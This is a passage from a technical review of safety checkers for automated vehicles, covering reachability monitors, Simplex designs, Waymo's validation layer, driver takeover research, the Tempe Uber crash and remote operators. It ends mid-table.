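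### Reachable sets

A following-distance rule compresses the future into one formula. A reachability check calculates it afresh at every step, for whatever manoeuvre the planner has proposed. Musau and colleagues built such a check for a model racing car one-tenth of full size. It works as follows:

1. The checker takes the car's position, speed and heading, with a margin of error for each, and the command that the advanced controller wants to carry out.
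2. It calculates a series of boxes that together contain every position the car could reach in the next second.
3. It does the same for the other cars, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
4. If the car's boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the checker labels the command unsafe.
5. It repeats the calculation with smaller time steps, which gives tighter boxes, until its 25 milliseconds run out. If the last result is still unsafe, a safety controller takes over.

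The boxes always cover more ground than the car could reach, so the checker can reject a safe command. If its model and margins are right, it never approves a command that leads to a collision within the second.

The team tested three advanced controllers in simulation at speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, with other cars on the track. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs without the checker and 60 with it. The counts below are calculated from the team's percentages.

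| Advanced controller | Runs with a collision, no checker | Runs with a collision, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Learned network that steers from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

The checker eliminated collisions for the path follower and cut them by about 70% for the learned network. Collisions rose for the gap-seeking controller in Musau and colleagues' results, although they write that collisions fell. With the checker running, all ten of that controller's collisions occurred at the lowest speed, in the races with fewer cars.

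These failures are consistent with the theory, because the team had not verified the safety controller. It was a slower version of the same gap-seeking program, so nothing guaranteed that a safe action would always remain available. The one-second horizon was also short. A car can avoid collisions for the next second yet already be unable to avoid one after that. When the team extended the horizon substantially, the remaining collisions disappeared, but the safety controller drove much more of the time.

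Uncertainty also reduces how often the learned network drives. With an exact model of the car and its exact position, the network drove 80% of the time. When the team allowed the model's parameters to vary by 45%, that share fell to 38%. Estimating the position from sensors, as on a real road, cut the network's share from 77% to 1.6%, because the boxes became so large that they nearly always touched something.

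Assuming that other cars hold their course keeps their boxes small, but the assumption fails when a car swerves. Allowing for every possible swerve would make the check sounder but the car much more hesitant, as with the cautious method that Chakraborty and colleagues compared with SPARQ.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A collision-free path can still run a red light. To test for this, engineers can translate traffic law into temporal logic, the family of notations that FAME uses for its perception rules. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) did this for the moment when a light turns from green to amber.

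The right response to an amber light depends on two distances from the stop line. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X_0 is the greatest distance from which it can clear the junction before the light turns red. Take a car at 20 m/s that responds in half a second and brakes gently at 4 m/s², so X_C is 60 metres. If amber lasts three seconds and the car must travel 15 metres past the line to clear the junction, X_0 is 45 metres. A car that is 50 metres away when the light changes is in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone. Gentle braking would stop it 10 metres past the line, and at a steady speed it would still be in the junction when the light turned red.

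Aniculaesei and Elhajji derived three rules from the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European traffic law:

- If the light is red or amber and the car is at distance X_C, it must brake progressively.
- If the light has just turned amber and the car is between X_0 and X_C, it must make an emergency stop.
- If the light has just turned amber and the car is at X_0 or closer, it must drive on.

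The emergency-stop rule reads as follows in linear temporal logic, which divides time into steps:

G((green(t−1) ∧ amber(t)) ∧ (X_0 < d ∧ d < X_C) → X EmergencyBraking)

G again means "always", d is the distance to the stop line, and the X before EmergencyBraking means "at the next step". The car in the example would stop in 35 metres if it braked at 8 m/s², well short of the line. The rule is stricter than the treaty, which allows a vehicle to pass an amber light if it cannot stop safely. A sudden stop also carries some risk from the traffic behind.

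Turning the rules into software introduced further differences. The progressive-braking formula applies when the distance equals X_C. A program that samples the distance at intervals would almost never observe that exact value, so the code tests whether the distance is at least X_C. The formula also covers amber, while the corresponding code tests for red and for the red-and-amber phase before green. These changes may be sensible, but a proof about the formulas would not cover the code, whereas the proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* does cover its code.

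The team tested the monitor in a simulator, with a person driving manually in place of the automated driving system. In 100 approaches to a red light at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke the rules. In a sample run, the monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds. Because the light was red in these scenarios, they provide little evidence about the dilemma zone.

A second experiment tested whether the monitor found the right light. The monitor uses a learned detector to find lights and lidar to measure their distance. In 27 trials, each at a different distance, it found every relevant light within 76 metres and none beyond. With the braking figures used above, a car can stop gently within 76 metres from up to about 82 km/h. The measured distances were accurate to 0.4 metres. The detector also treated some lights for other lanes as relevant, making one or two such errors at 20 to 25 metres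 from the junction and three or four within 10 metres. Even if the monitor's logic is perfect, these errors could make it stop a car at a green light because the next lane has a red one.

### A correct check on a wrong picture

The traffic-light monitor is an example of a general problem, which is that a checker can be wrong when perception is wrong. A following-distance formula depends on the speed of the car in front. If perception reports 20 m/s when the true speed is 18 m/s, the checker requires 40 metres when the car needs 45. If perception misses the car in front, the checker fails as it did with the pedestrian who vanished from the object list.

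Jackson and colleagues argue that the classic Simplex design focuses on the wrong part of a car. It gives the controller a simple, verified counterpart, but perception is more complicated than the controller and more likely to fail. In most designs the checker relies on the same perception as the planner, so engineers would have to verify that perception too, which they cannot do without a full specification.

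Jackson and colleagues concluded that a checker with its own simple perception cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at the same time. A verifiable checker has to be small. A tolerant one steps in only when there is real danger, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. In falling snow, for example, a lidar checker that treats every reflection as an obstacle will stop the car for snowflakes. A crude filter removes the snow but may also remove real obstacles, and a filter good enough to tell them apart is hard to verify. Jackson and colleagues think RSS that uses the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive, but probably not verifiable.

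These checks can miss some errors even when every distance is right. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and standard Simplex switches test distances and speeds, and were not designed to detect when a driving model gets wrong which direction it should go. The paper adapts a Simplex switch to check the model's direction instead.

### Evidence from the planner

Jackson and colleagues' own solution requires the main system to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate is a selection of sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the main system can choose among them but cannot forge any. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it.

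The main system submits a set of lidar points as a certificate that the lane ahead is clear. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocks the line between it and the sensor. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that no gap between them is larger than a set limit. If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The main system may use any method to leave out points that come from snowflakes. If it mistakenly leaves out points from a fallen branch, the missing points create a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

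The team tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, and it responded correctly in both cases. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filtered the snow and produced the certificate. The team verified the monitor by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

The certificate does not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the points. A fault in the planner can also stop the car on an empty road, because the planner then produces no valid evidence. The largest obstacle today is that the method needs a planner that can supply evidence for its actions. A network that turns camera images directly into steering does not naturally do this, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

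### An obstacle detector with a known range

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, took the route that Jackson and colleagues had rejected and gave the safety layer its own simple perception. They kept it verifiable by asking very little of it. The layer only has to establish that an obstacle exists, and does not classify it. It uses a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points into clusters, whose behaviour engineers can derive from geometry. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

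y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Obstacles must be taller to be detectable from further away. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. An obstacle 0.7 metres tall is then detectable up to 50 metres away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. Below that speed, the safety layer can guarantee that the car stops for any stationary obstacle of at least that height. Above it, the car may detect the obstacle too late.

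While the car drives, the safety layer compares its own detections with those of the learned system. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the layer overrides that system and stops the car.

The guarantee assumes working sensors and brakes, and covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car also stops more often than it needs to, because the safety layer has no lane data and treats a car parked beside the lane much like one parked in it. Only a learned component could supply that data, and safety standards do not allow unverified outputs in a safety layer.

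### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

*Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, relaxes the separation in both directions. The safety layer can ask the planner to try again before it brakes:

1. The learned planner proposes an action. If the safety layer verifies that the action meets its constraints, the car carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the safety layer tells the planner which constraints the action violated, such as the location of an obstacle that it missed, and the planner computes a new action.
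3. If the new action passes verification, the car carries it out. If it does not, the safety layer applies its own safe action, which is to brake.

By the main theorem, this procedure always returns an action that meets the safety constraints, provided that three assumptions hold. First, verification must be sound, meaning that any action it passes meets the constraints. Second, a safe action must always remain available, in the sense defined earlier. Third, the safety software must be operating within the limits for which its designers proved it correct. The proof is short because every action the procedure can return either has passed a sound check or is the safe action.

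The theorem covers one decision at a time, with the car in a fixed state. To cover a whole trip, the constraints must also reject any action that would leave the car without a safe option at the next step. The car keeps moving while the planner computes a second answer, so that answer must arrive before it is too late to brake.

The safety layer may use some learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues treat the driving software as a network of functions through which faults can spread, and they classify each learned function by its relation to the obstacle detector that the safety layer guards.

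| Relation to the obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither feeds the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Image preprocessing | No, since one fault could then defeat both the detector and the safety layer |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Planning | No, since the analysis does not cover feedback loops |

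When lane positions are available, the safety layer can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignore anything further away. As in Perception Simplex, the guarantee is that the car does not hit the obstacle if the obstacle detector is the only thing that fails.

If lane detection fails along with obstacle detection, neither Perception Simplex nor the newer Synergistic Simplex offers a guarantee, but Synergistic Simplex carries more risk. Its safety layer may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle, so a brief lane error that would have been harmless on its own can disable the only working check on obstacles. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane positions is unsafe anyway, and they call the extra risk marginal, but their formulas allow it to be large. Suppose the lane error alone would cause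 an unsafe plan 10% of the time, a missed obstacle would do so 90% of the time, and the lane error misleads the safety layer 90% of the time. The chance of an unsafe plan is then 91% with no safety layer, 10% with Perception Simplex and 83% with Synergistic Simplex.

How often both functions fail together therefore matters a great deal. The definition of independence does not determine this, because it requires only that neither function feeds the other. Two outputs of a single network can meet the definition and still share the network's earlier layers, where one fault could corrupt both.

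The measured gains come from small tests in simulators, with no moving traffic. The team simulated missed detections by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system crashed in all ten runs, and both safety designs stopped the car every time. With an obstacle just outside the lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten because it kept stopping the car. The version with lane positions completed seven, taking about 15 seconds per route, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

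The end-to-end network in these runs could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so the team tested replanning separately, with a different planner. The car got past the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the braking zone. Nobody has yet tested the two directions in one system.

### Waymo's validation layer

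The AI-based validation layer in Waymo's taxis is the best-known checker on public roads. In August 2026, Waymo called it a "hard backstop" against any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers the layer non-negotiable for operating driverless cars at scale, and Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. But the layer is very different from a 32-line monitor because its techniques include reasoning inspired by generative AI.

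Some of the arguments for a checker still apply. Checking a finished trajectory is generally easier than producing one, even if the checker is learned. A separate layer with a veto can also block a bad path without anyone knowing why the planner chose it. Learned components may even make the layer more useful by reducing stops for harmless objects such as paper bags, since frequent needless stops would be hazardous. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, Waymo seems to have prioritized tolerance and sensitivity over verifiability.

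The argument that a checker can be trusted because engineers have verified it is much weaker for a model-based checker. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor too complex to verify adds little more confidence than a second implementation would, which is less than people often assume. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) says that engineers using a checker with a language-based planner must ensure that the checker does not itself misinterpret the scene or hallucinate. The theorem behind Synergistic Simplex also requires a sound verifier, and no one can currently prove that a large network is sound.

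Whether engineers can rely on verifying the fixed checks depends on how Waymo combines them with the learned parts. If the fixed checks on physics and traffic law have the final veto, and the learned parts can only reject additional paths, engineers could still verify the fixed checks. An error in the learned parts could then cause needless interventions but could not let through a path that the fixed checks forbid. This no longer holds if the learned parts can approve a path on their own or overrule a fixed limit. Waymo has not published which design it uses.

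Even fixed checks need accurate information about the road. If the layer relies on validation signals from Waymo's trajectory decoder to approve paths, it does not meet the conditions in *Synergistic Simplex*, because the information comes from the component being tested. A separate lidar channel like the one in Perception Simplex would avoid this problem for stationary obstacles. Waymo's taxis have the sensors for such a channel, but neither of the company's accounts mentions one.

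Simplex also depends on a safe fallback action being available at every moment, but Waymo's two accounts do not describe the manoeuvre that follows a rejection or explain why the taxi could always carry it out. They give no rate of missed or false alarms for the layer either. Waymo's reported low crash rate is good evidence about the safety of the taxi as a whole, but it does not show how much the layer contributes, because the planner may seldom propose a dangerous path.

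## How well does a person in the vehicle judge when to intervene?

A driver looks at the road directly, so they can notice a pedestrian whom the planner and its checker have both missed. Drivers' lapses also tend to come from things that don't affect the software, such as boredom or a phone, which makes a common-cause failure less likely. But a driver can look straight at a hazard and still wait for the car to brake. How well they judge when to step in depends a good deal on the role the vehicle's design gives them.

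A Level 2 driver has to notice errors without a prompt. So does the safety operator of a test vehicle, even if the developer hopes to remove the operator later. A Level 3 user only has to respond when the ADS asks them to take over. In each case, the person has to complete four steps.

| Step | Supervising | Responding to a request |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See, with no alert, that something is wrong | Hear, see or feel the request |
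| Understand the scene | Keep track of the traffic throughout the drive | Work out the traffic situation from scratch |
| Choose | Judge whether the car will cope, and if not, whether to brake or steer | Judge whether to brake, steer or simply carry on |
| Act | Move hands and feet to the controls | Put down a phone or book, then do the same |

Judging when to intervene is hard because a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up the time they need to brake themselves.

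### How long a takeover takes

Most experiments measure takeover time, which is how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button after the request to take over, or after the critical event if there is no request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, covering 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times from these studies, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

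Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had to take over. The slowest average came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A long takeover time is therefore not always a bad sign, and a short one can mean that the driver braked or swerved violently because a collision was close.

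Some studies varied one condition at a time, which shows its effect more clearly.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
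| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice matters when interpreting all the other figures, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a car owner might get their first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where people know they can't be hurt and may not rush.

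### The slow tail

Collisions depend on the slowest responses, which an average hides. Suppose 100 drivers each have 8 seconds to respond. If all of them take 2.7 seconds, nobody crashes. If 95 take 2 seconds and the other five would take 16, the average is still 2.7 seconds, but five drivers crash. An experiment that stopped at the collision would record no takeover time for those five, so the reported average would fall to 2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that published averages leave out people who never responded.

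They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread, so the average can help estimate the slowest responses, but not well enough to set a safe time limit. Accidents may come from responses slower than 99.999% of others, as when a driver has fallen asleep, and a study with 20 or even 100 participants is very unlikely to include one. Even ordinary responses vary widely when there is no emergency. In one experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond.

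UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to stay safe even if the driver responds slowly or not at all. The car keeps driving while its request to take over, called a transition demand, is active, and it must make the alert more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. A driver who needs 16 seconds to respond then finds the car slowing down or stopped. The system must also check throughout the drive that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or a deliberate head movement in the last 30 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer by itself.

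One of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss judged 10 seconds adequate, and another found that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. But the system issues a transition demand only when it detects a problem, so it issues none when a detector loses a pedestrian without flagging an error.

### Failures that give no alarm

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would intervene when an apparently automated car failed to react to an obstacle. Seventy-six people each supervised the car for 30 minutes on a Swedish test track as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation and made it appear highly reliable. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres, or 3 seconds,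 away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers had told the participants to supervise continuously and explained the system's limits. Sixty had classroom training. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road, so most of the crashes happened while the driver was looking at it. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

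Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the same drives frame by frame. Drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. All of them reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object, but they did so after the event, so their ratings may partly be an explanation of why they had not acted.

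On the Swedish test track, thirty of the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, and this made no difference to how they responded. But Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that after a silent failure, hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. Every hands-on driver also responded before the car drifted across the lane boundary. The results may differ because the failures were of different kinds. A person holding the wheel can feel and correct a drift without much thought, but on the Swedish track the car held its lane perfectly, and the driver had to work out that it was not going to avoid the object.

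The delay between seeing and acting also appears when people have little reason to trust the system. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator on urban roads at 30 mph (48 km/h). They told participants that the automation could not detect hazards. In all three dangerous events, participants looked at the hazard about as early as they did when driving manually, but acted later.

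| Event | Extra delay with automation |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.05 s |

At that speed, a vehicle travels about 13 metres in one second. Manual drivers also slowed or steered more often for pedestrians who walked to the kerb and then stopped. Lee and colleagues describe manual drivers as proactive and supervisors as reactive. Participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, so part of the delay may come from hesitation to switch it off. The hazards also appeared roughly once a minute, which should have kept people more alert than an ordinary commute would.

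### The Tempe crash

The drivers in the Swedish experiment were watching the road, but the operator of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, was not. On the night of 18 March 2018, the vehicle, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own developmental ADS, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

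| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software predicts will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software again has an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
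| 1.2 | The software has a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A monitor that compared successive frames might have flagged the changing classifications seconds before the software detected an emergency.

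The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no alert that it had begun. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. By then braking could not prevent the collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

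Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

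That left the operator as the main protection. Uber expected her to watch the road and the automated driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had handled the notes. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it.

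The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. That seems right, though more than a quarter of the Swedish drivers hit the object despite having about 3 seconds after it reappeared. The alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to use, since even the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection was more than three times as long.

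The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking and left the Volvo system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

### Complacency and trust

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. Studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and industrial monitoring have found the same thing. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they can become worse at supervising a system as it becomes more reliable. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to correct the software about twice a week if it made a serious error every 100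 miles. If it made one every 10,000 miles, they would have to correct it about once a year, probably after months of watching the road without needing to intervene.

Complacency leads drivers to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. Asking drivers whether they are paying attention is therefore a weak safeguard. A commentary, *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, says a supervising driver who has tuned out may need tens of seconds to regain awareness.

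Some users watch the automation closely and others don't. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a user of Tesla's driver-assistance software who had experience monitoring aircraft systems said they were "always looking for it to make a mistake". A user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* admitted to "just not paying attention". Interviews like these don't show how common each habit is.

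False alarms, by contrast, lower trust. People who get many needless alerts tend to respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When RiskMonitor was set to catch most of the dangerous plans, nearly two in three of its flags were false, and a driver who heard every one would soon learn to discount them. Likewise, a driver who has used the accelerator to override several needless stops may also override a necessary one. Tesla users in *Opportunities and Challenges* described sudden braking and hesitation at junctions that they had to override quickly.

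A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the driver to sort real alerts from false ones when a monitor is uncertain. Drivers stop listening if the system alerts them to everything, but if it holds back doubtful alerts, as Uber's did for one second, they may not know that they need to intervene.

### What drivers catch

Staged failures and crashes show supervision at its weakest. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of takeovers in ordinary driving, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Each record combines 20 seconds of road video with data on the car's motion, the driver's actions and the state of the assistance system.

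Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the video shows a vehicle that the logged data omitted, registered late or described inconsistently. These takeovers are good evidence that people catch things that software misses, although the recordings do not show which part was at fault, and the carmakers' internal data on which vehicle the system was following are not available.

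The records also suggest that drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the seconds before, when driver assistance was on. They compared the simulated driving with the real driving using looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.2 per second. For every 0.01 by which the real value exceeded the simulated one, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. But adding this comparison to predictions based on the traffic situation alone raised the AUROC only from 75.6% to 76.5%.

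The danger often continues for a few seconds after a person takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They measured time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to ease, and about a quarter had not eased after five seconds.

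Time to collision can fall even when the driver responds well. With a gap s and closing speed c, it starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by more than c²/s. If the gap is 30 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the vehicle ahead holds its speed, that threshold is 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes at a steady 2 m/s² will match the other vehicle's speed with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision will first drop from 3 seconds to about 2.2. Some of the narrowing that Wang and Zhou recorded is therefore a normal part of successful braking. A late takeover can still leave very little room. In 40% of the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

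The collection can't show how often drivers fail to step in, the equivalent of a monitor's missed alarms, because every record begins with a takeover. The drivers may also be unusual, since many contributed recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts install themselves.

### Better alerts and driver monitoring

Alerts are the easiest part to improve. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, estimates that takeover alerts cut takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that alerts shorten takeover time, but by only 0.58 seconds, a much smaller effect, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They think new kinds of alert will bring only small further gains, and that manufacturers would do better to train drivers, stop them using handheld devices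 and build longer-range sensors.

Driver monitoring uses a camera, or sensors in the steering wheel, to check whether the driver is paying attention. In the Swedish experiments, reminders based on where people were looking kept their eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel. The reminders did not prevent the 21 crashes, because a camera can't detect whether someone understands that the car will not stop.

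Driver monitoring may still identify people who are likely to crash. A further analysis of the same drives, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, linked three habits during the half hour before the hazard with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common, seen in 70% of those who crashed. A car that detected these habits could switch to a more cautious mode or withdraw the assistance before any hazard appeared. Some Tesla users already report being locked out of the system after ignoring its prompts.

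Someone also has to act on what the camera records. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

Victor and colleagues concluded that reminders and instructions were not enough. They recommended that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system is only assisting.

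## What happens when the vehicle asks a remote operator?

Driverless taxis still encounter scenes that their software can't interpret, such as a lane that road workers have half closed with cones. Developers therefore employ remote operators who can look through the vehicle's cameras and help. The vehicle has usually slowed or stopped before the operator gets involved, so the operator seldom has to make the kind of three-second decision that more than a quarter of the drivers on the Swedish test track got wrong.

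### Advice and control

A lost connection matters more in remote driving, where the vehicle has no driver until a fallback takes over, than in remote assistance, where the ADS is still driving.

Most US developers describe their operators as assistants. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility, answering the same questions from a US senator, says the same of its vehicles.

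Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the robotaxi is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's tool is more limited: a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says that it has no remote drivers, although setting a car moving at a fixed speed and steering angle is close to driving it. The company also says that, as of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

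Remote operators' advice has limits when a car has to move immediately. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### One request from start to finish

Waymo describes its procedure in *Fleet response* (2024) and in its letter to the senator. Suppose a taxi approaches roadworks where an unusual arrangement of cones makes it unclear which lane is closed.

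1. The ADS recognises that the scene is ambiguous and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may ask even when it could proceed without help.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with the right certification. Agents don't watch particular cars between requests.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software perceives, and can rewind the video.
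4. The agent answers the question, asks the car to use a certain lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. The ADS compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's videos, a remote agent proposes a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car sets off once the road is clear.

A remote agent takes seconds to answer on average, and the ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. It also says that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which the ADS does alone. Remote assistance therefore could not help when a pedestrian disappears from the object list for half a second.

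Other developers ask the operator to judge a plan the vehicle proposes. Motional's letter describes a car that stops at a blocked pick-up area and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. May Mobility's operators approve manoeuvres that go beyond the driving behaviour the company has pre-authorised. Approving a plan is quicker than devising one, but an operator who approves sound plans all day may become complacent, as drivers who supervise automation do.

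The procedure works only if the car detects that it is uncertain. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 over their behaviour at closed freeway lanes. The company counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. For now, it is addressing the problem by keeping the taxis off freeways.

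A request can also go unanswered. Aurora says its truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro say their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection.

### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote operators to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its findings the following month in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and compared the companies' one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. A dash marks a figure missing from the findings.

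| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
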